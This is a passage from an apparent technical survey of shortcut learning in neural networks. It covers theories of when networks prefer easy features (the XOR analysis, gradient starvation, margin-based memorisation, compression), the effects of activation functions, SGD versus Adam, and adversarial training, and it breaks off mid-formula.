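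Some of these changes may have made the background less predictive as well as less available. If most of the background is missing, even a person may be unable to tell water from land. This objection applies less to removing colour, since a lake usually still looks like a lake in black and white.

Scimeca and colleagues found a less clear order among the cues in faces than in their drawn objects. They trained networks on photographs in which ethnicity, gender and age, as labelled in the dataset, all predicted the answer. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue dominated. The three cues together did not seem to account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used something unlabelled. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. On Waterbirds and two other image collections, the labelling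 easiest for a network to learn could differ from the one given by the shortcut alone, because it combined the shortcut with the intended feature.

The order of preference thus holds at least roughly in natural images, but features there are less separate than in the planted data. None of these checks used text, and Paren did not test whether the parity results transfer to natural data.

### Ease and robustness

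The networks in these experiments relied on some features more than on others that were equally predictive. Five architectures across two studies relied on colour over shape, and every type of network that Shah and colleagues tried relied on the linear feature over the slabs. The view that a classifier uses "any available signal" therefore needs qualifying, since a classifier can fail to use a signal that is perfectly predictive and learnable.

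Predictivity still affects which features networks learn. With enough examples, Paren's networks learned the more predictive of two parities, but those of Shah and colleagues relied on a 95% predictive feature even with 40,000 examples and perfectly predictive alternatives. The difference may depend on how much switching features would reduce error. Replacing an 85% predictive feature with a perfect one removes three times as many errors as replacing a 95% predictive one, and a network can memorise a few exceptions more easily than many. Under the compression account of Marty and colleagues, more data should also favour complex features that predict better.

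Whether a bias toward easy features makes a network more or less robust to small perturbations depends on the data. In the experiments that varied scale, the easier feature was also the more robust one, because reversing a signal 64 times as large takes a perturbation 64 times as large. Judged by scale, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs should be hard to learn, yet standard networks use them. They may be easy for image networks in some other way, or predictive enough to make up for being faint. The experiments here can't distinguish these explanations, because none of them planted such a pattern next to a visible object.

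Shah and colleagues did study a simpler case in which the easier features were less robust. Their theorem holds even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab feature does. They also trained networks adversarially on ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features, with the gaps between classes three times as wide in the 7-slab features. The most robust classifier would have used all twenty. But whenever training succeeded, the networks used only the 5-slab features, and when the perturbations became too large for those features to withstand, accuracy fell to chance.

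## Theories of when a shortcut is learned instead of the intended feature

Some of the networks in the previous section switched to the more predictive feature when they had enough data, while others kept using the easier one. Researchers have offered three theories of when a network learns a shortcut. The first is based on how fast gradient descent learns each feature, the second on the margins of the solution that training approaches, and the third on the number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct its errors. All three concern robustness to a change of setting.

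### A race between a shortcut and XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task with a linear shortcut and a nonlinear intended feature. Each input consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The intended feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers: the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut. It matches the label on the majority of examples and differs from it on the minority, a fraction λ. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random. A network that uses only the shortcut gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

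The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and all its weights start small. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network can't lower its loss by memorising examples. Four neurons could compute XOR exactly.

Training begins with a very short phase of sign alignment, in which each neuron's weight on the third input takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron that pushes the answer towards +1 therefore responds more strongly when the third input is +1.

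From then on the shortcut weight grows exponentially. If its size is |w|, each step adds an amount proportional to η(|w| + θ), where η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the starting weights. The weights used for XOR also grow in proportion to their own size, but the term added to that size is smaller than θ by a factor of roughly √d. This is because any neuron can use the third input immediately, but it helps with XOR only to the extent that its first two weights already form the right combination. At the start, that combination is a tiny part of a random weight vector. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the third input on almost every example.

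The gap widens during the rest of training. The margin is now about m on majority examples and about −m on minority ones, where m is an average of the squared shortcut weights. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which for a majority example is about e^(−m) once m is large. Most of the data therefore barely changes the weights. Each minority example still contributes a lot, but there are very few of them, so the XOR weights hardly grow.

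LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, then after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as d grows. The same kind of network would have learned XOR in about that many steps if the third input had been random, so the shortcut keeps the network from learning XOR.

The condition on λ comes from the last phase. By its end, m has reached roughly log log d, so the pull of a majority example has fallen to roughly 1/log d. If the minority's share of the data is well below that, its combined pull is too weak to stop the shortcut weight from growing. Formally, the minority's share has to shrink to zero as d grows, but 1/log d falls so slowly that λ = 0.01 is below it for every d up to about 10^43. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, though, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular dataset qualifies.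 In a simulation with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the shortcut dominated in the way the theorem describes.

### What happens when the exceptions don't vanish

If λ stays constant, the shortcut weight stops growing when m reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. At that point, the small gradients from the many majority examples balance the large opposing gradients from the few examples that the network gets wrong. But the gradients from both groups still move the XOR weights in the same direction, so those weights can keep growing.

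LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this for a single simplified neuron that starts from the balance point. Its XOR weights grow exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ).

Suppose the XOR weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05. The formula then implies that XOR overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps if λ is 0.1, 1,700 steps if it is 0.01, and 11,400 steps if it is 0.001. So rarer exceptions delay this but don't prevent it.

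Simulations of the whole network broadly agree with this. For large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. Those neurons had small shortcut weights, but others kept the shortcut, so the network never fully dropped it. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and they have no proof for a network with many neurons.

Their paper gives a theoretical basis to earlier experiments. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on pairs of parities and on pairs of "staircase" functions, in which learning the simpler terms helps with the more complex ones. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. Simpler shortcuts delayed this more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature caused some delay.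 The shortcut's strength had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose steeply. With limited data, the delay led to poor accuracy.

Networks trained on staircase functions learned parts of the shortcut and parts of the intended feature at the same time, which complicates the view that they learn one before the other. The balance depended on how complex and how predictive each feature was.

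### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in the XOR task is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Once a network classifies an example confidently by one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network does not learn the other useful features in it.

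They formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger would lower the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a linearised network with a little weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden neurons, trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate the crescents by a narrow gap, the network learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and ran very close to the points. Training longer, adding weight decay or changing the optimiser didn't restore the curve.

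Gradient starvation can sometimes help. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the strong feature still predicts the label in the new setting.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the XOR task, training for longer may eventually lead the network to learn the intended feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which longer training doesn't help, even though the intended feature is linear and perfectly predictive.

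In their data, one coordinate of each example equals the label. A second, the shortcut, has size 10 and the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes. They tested it on data in which the shortcut has the label's sign only 10% of the time.

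After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier correctly classified every training example but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples whose shortcut had the right sign and about 30% on the exceptions, whose shortcut had the wrong sign. It had classified the exceptions in the training set by memorising their noise.

Training prefers this solution because it again approaches the maximum-margin solution, here the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Memorising a few exceptions can take less weight than using the intended feature. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, 10,000 noise coordinates and only ten exceptions:

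- **Intended feature alone.** A weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared size of the weights is 1.
- **Shortcut alone.** A weight of 0.1 gives 99,990 examples a margin of 1, because the shortcut has size 10. The ten exceptions have a margin of −1.
- **Shortcut and noise.** The classifier can correct the exceptions by adding 2/10,000 of each one's noise, multiplied by its label, to the weights on the noise coordinates. Since the squared length of an example's noise is about 10,000, each exception gains about 2 and ends up with a margin near 1. For all other examples, these weights shift the margin by only about 0.06, in a random direction.

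The squared size of the combined weights is 0.1² + 10 × (2/10,000)² × 10,000 = 0.014. Slightly larger weights, with a squared size of about 0.02, also cover the random shifts. According to a bound in Puli and colleagues' proof, any classifier that relies more on the intended feature than on the shortcut would need a squared size of at least 0.24. The maximum-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the shortcut. It would get a new exception wrong, because the noise would be different.

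This case has ten times as many examples as coordinates, so the problem is not simply that the model is too large for its data. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut whenever exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates for each exception. The constants in the proof are extremely loose and require millions of times as many coordinates as exceptions, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment with 300 coordinates.

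The experiments support the mechanism. With 200 coordinates instead of 300, the classifier still gave the shortcut some weight but reached 100% test accuracy, apparently because it had less noise it could use to memorise examples. A network with one hidden layer has more ways to memorise, and it stayed below 40% test accuracy when trained on 3,000 examples with just 100 coordinates.

### Penalising large margins

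The maximum-margin solution only requires each margin to be at least 1, so the majority can have much larger margins than the exceptions. Puli and colleagues show that if there are more training examples than coordinates, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same margin uses only the intended feature. Using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there are too few noise coordinates to cancel the differences exactly.

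To push training towards equal margins, they use losses that start to rise again when a margin gets too large. The simplest adds a multiple of the squared output to the cross-entropy loss. All four losses they tried greatly reduced reliance on the shortcut in the linear task, and three brought test accuracy to 100% within 5,000 passes. On the same kind of data with 800 coordinates, test accuracy reached only about 50% with ordinary weight decay, and stronger decay made it worse. This fits the account, in which training favours the shortcut because it needs so little weight.

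They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds and two other standard datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. The figures are accuracies on the worst group, averaged over two runs. They used group labels to choose the training settings for the first pair of columns but not for the second.

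| Dataset | Standard loss | Four margin losses | Standard loss, no group labels | Four margin losses, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The gains are consistent but much smaller than in the linear task. One reason may be that the intended feature doesn't predict the label perfectly in real data. Puli and colleagues found many mislabelled hair colours in CelebA, for example. The baseline, the standard loss, is also unstable. Changing the learning rate and weight decay moved its worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both settings work because they also stop margins from growing.

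Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the squared-output penalty, which they called spectral decoupling, to counter gradient starvation. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label on about 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and adding the penalty raised this to 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

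In that experiment, colour predicted the labels better than shape did, so the training data justified relying on it. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images, more than the 85% that colour can explain, so the network must also have memorised some exceptions. On blank coloured images, the network trained with the penalty still followed colour, but with much less confidence, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test setting, so the 68.4% figure is optimistic.

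The two groups disagree about why the penalty works. Puli and colleagues point out that the starvation proof assumes nearly orthogonal examples. In their linear task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value overlap heavily, because the shortcut alone contributes 100 to their inner product. The proof therefore doesn't apply, but the penalty still works. Starvation in the informal sense may still happen there, but it can't determine the final outcome, because a linear classifier trained with this loss approaches the same solution whichever feature it learns first. In a deeper network, the order of learning could have a lasting effect, so both explanations may be partly right.

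### Counting bits

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues sets aside the path of training and asks which rule gives the shortest description of the labels. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples when they already have the inputs. You could send a predictive model first and then use its probabilities to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label it considers nearly certain takes almost none. The theory predicts that a trained network will behave like the model that minimises

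model bits + N × excess bits per example,

where the excess is the average number of bits lost by using this model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

We can compare three hypothetical models for a task like Waterbirds. The shortcut model uses only the background, takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.5 bits per example. The intended model uses the bird, takes 2,000 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.05 bits per example. The full model also infers where each photograph was taken, perhaps from traces left by the camera, and applies the rule that holds there. It takes 20,000 bits to describe and has no excess.

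| Examples (N) | Shortcut model | Intended model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **700** | 2,050 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | **2,200** | **2,200** | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | **4,000** | 20,000 |
| 360,000 | 180,200 | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 52,000 | **20,000** |

The intended model begins to require the fewest total bits at N = 1,800/0.45 = 4,000 examples, when its saving of 0.45 bits per example offsets its extra 1,800 bits. The full model replaces it at N = 18,000/0.05 = 360,000, when a saving of 0.05 bits per example offsets the full model's extra 18,000 bits. Between these sizes, a network should use the bird. With fewer examples it uses the shortcut, and with more it learns details of the training locations that may mislead it in new locations.

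The window depends on all three models. If the shortcut's excess were only 0.1, the intended model would overtake it only after 36,000 examples. If the full model took only 2,100 bits, there would be no N at which the intended model needed the fewest total bits. If the intended feature had no excess, the window would have no upper limit, because no model could predict better. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because the network already has some of the information needed for complex features before it sees the task.

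The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to the real Waterbirds data. If the bird determines the label, a model that uses only the background and is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 more bits per image than a model that uses the bird, or about 1,400 bits across the 4,795 training images. The theory predicts that the model will rely on the background if the bird takes more than about 1,400 extra bits to learn.

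### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured a model's description length in bits using prequential coding, in which a network trains on a growing set of examples and at each stage predicts the next ones. The description length is the total amount by which the network's loss on these new examples exceeds its final loss. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They measured each feature separately, on data in which nothing else predicted the label, and used the results to predict which feature a network would use when several were available.

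The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, green meant a low digit and red a high one, and in the other the colours were reversed. The last column of pixels could carry a watermark, one of K random patterns specific to the image's environment. A network could work out the label from the colour and watermark together, but only if it had memorised all 2K patterns.

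The first scenario had no watermark. Shape always predicted the correct label, while colour did so 75% of the time because three quarters of the images came from one environment. As predicted, networks relied on colour when there were few examples and on shape when there were more.

For the second scenario, they split the images evenly between the environments, which made colour useless by itself. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermarks per environment. Networks relied mainly on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, but with more data they switched to the watermarks and became less robust to a change of setting.

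Marty and colleagues then varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks. They defined the switch as the number of examples at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. A less reliable colour cue made networks switch to shape sooner, and more watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value.

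That is a strong result for a theory that takes its inputs from separate training runs, but the conditions were favourable. The networks had only two hidden layers, because measuring the bits requires training from scratch many times. The candidate models used separate features, whereas the real networks blended the two around the switching point and changed over gradually. The theory predicts which feature a network will learn, but it takes as given that some features need more examples than others, so it does not explain why colour is easier for a network than shape.

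### Does more data help?

According to the compression theory, more data helps until the network learns the intended feature instead of the shortcut, and beyond that point it can do harm. This doesn't contradict the other two theories, because LaBonte and Muthukumar, and Puli and colleagues, study intended features that predict the label perfectly. For such features, the compression theory doesn't predict harm from more data either.

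Under the other theories, adding examples must be distinguished from training for longer. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the intended feature, while Puli and colleagues' classifier was still below chance after 50,000 passes, probably because Qiu and colleagues' networks kept receiving new examples. A network can memorise the exceptions in a fixed training set, and after that only new exceptions push it towards the intended feature. On the margin account, a larger training set with the same share of exceptions should therefore help once there are too many exceptions for the network to fit using noise, but further passes through the same data should not.

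Extra examples may not help the XOR network if they come in larger batches rather than more steps. In one version of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, with very small starting weights and very large batches, the network sees far more examples than it would need to learn XOR alone but still fails to learn it. They think this is because the small starting weights slow the learning of XOR further. A theory that depends only on N cannot explain such an effect. It also does not easily explain why Paren's transformers needed more training steps to benefit from more data.

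The theories disagree most clearly about the effect of adding examples on which the shortcut is right. Adding 9,000 such examples to a set of 1,000 with 100 exceptions raises the total excess of a shortcut-only model from about 470 bits to about 810, so the compression account predicts a shift towards the intended feature. In the XOR analysis, the same addition lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.01 and makes the XOR weights grow about four times more slowly, so the network should rely more on the shortcut after the same number of steps. The margin account predicts little change, because there are still 100 exceptions to memorise.

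LaBonte and Muthukumar cite several studies in which discarding majority examples improved accuracy on the minority. This fits their analysis and goes against the compression theory. The margin account's prediction is less clear. Puli and colleagues note that discarding examples changes the maximum-margin solution and might reduce reliance on the shortcut, but that a smaller dataset is also easier to overfit.

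The compression account also has difficulty explaining why Shah and colleagues' networks preferred a linear feature that was 95% predictive to slab features that were perfectly predictive. Encoding the labels of the 40,000 training examples takes about 11,500 more bits with the linear feature than with a slab feature. Compression can therefore explain the preference only if learning a slab feature takes at least 11,500 more bits than learning the linear one, about as many as guessing the first 11,500 labels would take. The margin account doesn't require this assumption, because the networks had memorised most of the exceptions.

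## Experiments that change the architecture, optimiser or training objective

The theories in the previous section assume that some features are easier for a network than others. If that ease comes from inductive bias, changing the network, the optimiser or the loss should change which features the network uses, even when the data stay the same. Most of the experiments below concern robustness to a change of setting. Adversarial training targets small perturbations, but it also affects how well a network performs in a new setting.

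### Networks with random weights

A network computes some function even before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked which kinds of function an untrained network tends to compute. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can form 128 patterns, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each pattern. There are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

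Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws, the second most common half that share, the third a third of it, and so on. The distribution of the random weights made little difference.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by compressing each function's list of 128 outputs with the Lempel–Ziv method, which builds a dictionary of recurring patterns. A repetitive list needs only a small dictionary and so has low complexity. Every high-probability function had low complexity by this measure, and the more probable functions also tended to have shorter logical formulas.

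In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) extended this to inputs that vary continuously and to many more architectures. They gave each network random weights, computed its output on a regular grid of points, and broke the resulting pattern into waves. Their main measure of complexity is the waves' average frequency, weighted by strength. A function with 90% of its strength at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 10 scores 1.9, while an even split scores 5.5. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, correlated closely with this one.

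Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed functions of low complexity, regardless of their depth and the size of their weights. But this was not true of neural networks in general:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Keep it low |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower it |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range | Lowers it and removes the effect of weight size |
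| Width | None |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activation functions | Raise it, especially with more layers or larger weights |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention layers do | Raises it |

Doubling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias doubles its output without changing the function's shape. Doubling the input to a sine makes it oscillate twice as fast, and a tanh with very large weights is close to a step function.

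Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. Learning therefore requires some bias, which may or may not suit the task.

### Whether the preference survives training

Gradient descent could in principle override a preference that exists among random networks. Testing whether it does requires varying the preference and then training the networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using ten-layer tanh networks on the same kind of seven-input task. They varied the preference by giving the networks random starting weights with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Larger starting weights weaken the simplicity bias of a tanh network but hardly affect that of a ReLU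 network.

In one experiment, each network was trained on 64 of the 128 input patterns until it made no errors, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with small starting weights made far fewer errors than those with large ones. They typically settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with large starting weights settled on more complex functions. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

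The size of the effect comes from the number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2^K for complexity K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this for small starting weights. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with K = 100 would together be 32 times as likely as those with K = 50. With the largest starting weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor.

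Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find, without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they took the share of random networks at that level and multiplied it by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the level's most accurate functions. Here (1 − ε)^m is the chance that a function with error rate ε makes no mistakes on m training examples. The predictions agreed well with the results of 1,000 SGD runs. On this task, then, training behaved much like drawing random weights and keeping the draws that fit the data.

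This gives the compression theory of Marty and colleagues a possible basis, since random weights most often produce functions with short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues say that their results explain why large networks generalise at all, but that SGD may add useful biases of its own. Larger starting weights and more layers also made tanh networks less accurate on photographs and handwritten digits, but these networks were too large for the full prediction.

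Two research groups using different measures have found that random ReLU networks favour simple functions, so this finding is well supported. It is less clear how well the complexity of the functions that random networks compute predicts which of two features a network will use. Depth barely changed this complexity for ReLU networks in experiments by Teney and colleagues, but Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers increased the bias towards a planted shortcut.

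### Activation functions that change the chosen feature

Teney and colleagues tested the link to shortcuts with images of handwritten digits placed next to a coloured band. The label was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. In one test set only the digit still predicted the label, and in another only the colour did. They trained small fully connected networks and multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant, which has much the same effect as increasing the weights.

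With a small constant, networks using tanh, Gaussian or sine activations relied on colour. As the constant rose, their accuracy on the digits improved up to a point and then fell. Accuracy seemed to peak when the complexity of the network's random functions matched that of the digits. Changing the constant therefore adjusts the bias towards the colour shortcut.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each task. They represented the function as a line through about 50 points and optimised the points using two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network with the activation function held fixed. The outer loop moves the points to reduce the network's error on examples held out from training. Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, which keeps the activation function from suiting only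 one network.

For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GELU, a smooth variant that is already in wide use. But it found clear improvements on other kinds of task:

- **Regression.** When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the learned activation functions were more accurate, and so were networks that computed more complex functions.
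- **Tables of data.** Across 16 datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, which suits a function with sharp steps. Some of these datasets still favoured simple functions.
- **Arithmetic.** On addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock, networks learned about ten times faster than with ReLU. A single activation function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks gave 61.5% accuracy on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

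These gains came with more complex functions, which is consistent with the explanation that ReLU's simplicity bias had limited the networks' performance. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the bias's role in different types of image task, so the classification results may not mean that the bias suits images in general.

Teney and colleagues also applied the search to shortcuts. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both predicted which of ten classes the image belonged to. A ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph, and another towards the digit.

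However, the search for the first of these used held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so it had information about the intended feature that standard training lacks. With enough further training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the digit. The activation function can thus change which feature a network uses at a given point in training without determining which one it uses in the end. Both demonstrations with shortcuts come from small networks and overlapping teams, so they need testing on larger networks and by other teams.

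Language models share some of this bias. Teney and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with new random weights each time. The sequences were relatively simple. Replacing the model's GELU activations with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

Comparing whole architectures after training is harder because several things change at once. In the *Sometimes less is more* task with five weak parities and one perfect parity, training on new examples in every batch helped the MLP but often made the transformer do worse. The paper attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the two models differed in more than architecture, so this explanation is uncertain.

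A low-capacity network can also help find shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem engineers have long struggled with probably depends on superficial features. If a very small network does well on such a problem, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This reasoning works only when the intended feature is too hard for the small network to learn.

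### SGD and Adam

Many experiments on simplicity bias use SGD, while language models are usually trained with Adam. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as the others. If Adam keeps no memory of earlier steps, only the sign of each gradient affects the update.

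*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which this difference changes the features a network learns. One class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well using only the horizontal coordinate, but the most accurate boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the single cluster.

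When a neuron responds to both clusters on the right, one cluster pulls it upwards and the other downwards, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel. If the horizontal gradient is 1 and the remaining vertical gradient is 0.01, gradient descent moves the neuron 100 times as far horizontally as vertically. An optimiser that uses only the gradient's signs moves it equally far in both directions. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends up with a straight boundary here and the sign-based method with a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. With Adam, a standard loss and 5,000 examples, they saw the same boundary shapes, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

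The difference was larger on tasks with a planted shortcut:

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit with a small coloured patch | Accuracy after the colours swap | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph | Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
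| Simple and complex Boolean features | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the task with photographs, the photograph always matched the label, while the digit matched it in 95% of training images. The results after retraining show that Adam helped the network encode the photograph. Before retraining, though, the network still followed the digit in most cases where the two disagreed, so its accuracy on those images was 14.2%, far below chance for two classes.

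Vasudeva and colleagues also report better worst-group accuracy with Adam on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a network must judge how two sentences relate, and words such as "not" are a shortcut for contradiction. These results go against the common view that SGD is the better choice for image networks, at least when the setting changes between training and testing.

Adam does not remove simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the linear feature with both SGD and other optimisers, and all the networks in *Sometimes less is more* that failed to learn difficult parities used Adam or a close variant. Vasudeva and colleagues cite one study of image-like data in which convolutional networks could generalise better with gradient descent than with Adam, and another in which the more robust optimiser depended on whether noise affected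 the coarse or the fine detail in the data.

Training settings may matter as much as the optimiser. The CelebA results of Puli and colleagues depended heavily on the learning rate and weight decay. Large values of both helped, so the effect of a large learning rate alone is unclear. Adam's advantage over SGD on shortcuts is large in several tasks, but the evidence comes mainly from one study, and the size of the gap could depend on how carefully each optimiser was tuned.

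Flatness, meaning that small shifts in the weights hardly change the loss, is another possible explanation for differences between optimisers, but the results do not seem to support it. Vasudeva and colleagues cite evidence that SGD reaches flatter solutions than Adam. If flatness protected networks from shortcuts, SGD should have done better, but it did worse. They also cite work in which flatness did not predict accuracy in new settings, and flatter solutions were sometimes less accurate.

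Sharpness-aware minimisation optimises directly for flat solutions. Crawford and colleagues studied how it affects a network's response to small perturbations, but their results do not show whether it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

### Adversarial training and the features it removes

Adversarial training changes the loss to favour robust features. The network has to classify attacked examples, so a feature that an attacker can reverse helps it little. This training makes networks much more robust to small perturbations, and several groups have reproduced the result. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by about 4.5 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

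The usual procedure need not remove fragile features completely, even from a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat the procedure as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last move. Suppose a feature has an average of 0.1 in the direction of the correct label, and the attacker can shift it by 0.2:

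1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker shifts its average to −0.1.
2. The best classifier for the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight.
3. The attacker now gains by shifting the feature the other way, to 0.3.
4. The best classifier gives it a positive weight again, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker could instead shift the feature by exactly 0.1, which would make it useless to the classifier. Balcan and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome of this kind, in which every fragile feature has a weight of zero. They also prove that taking turns can fail to reach it when there are many fragile features. In a test on artificial data, a classifier trained by taking turns had 100% accuracy on clean examples and 0% under attack.

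In a linear model, writing the worst attack as a formula and minimising the resulting loss directly avoids the problem. Deep networks have no such formula. But in practice the attacker and the model each take small gradient steps instead of fully optimising against the other, which may make the swings smaller. Adversarially trained networks do achieve robustness on CIFAR-10, so the failure is not inevitable.

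### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

To explain why adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues use a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. For a model with weights θ and an attack of size ε, they show that the average squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

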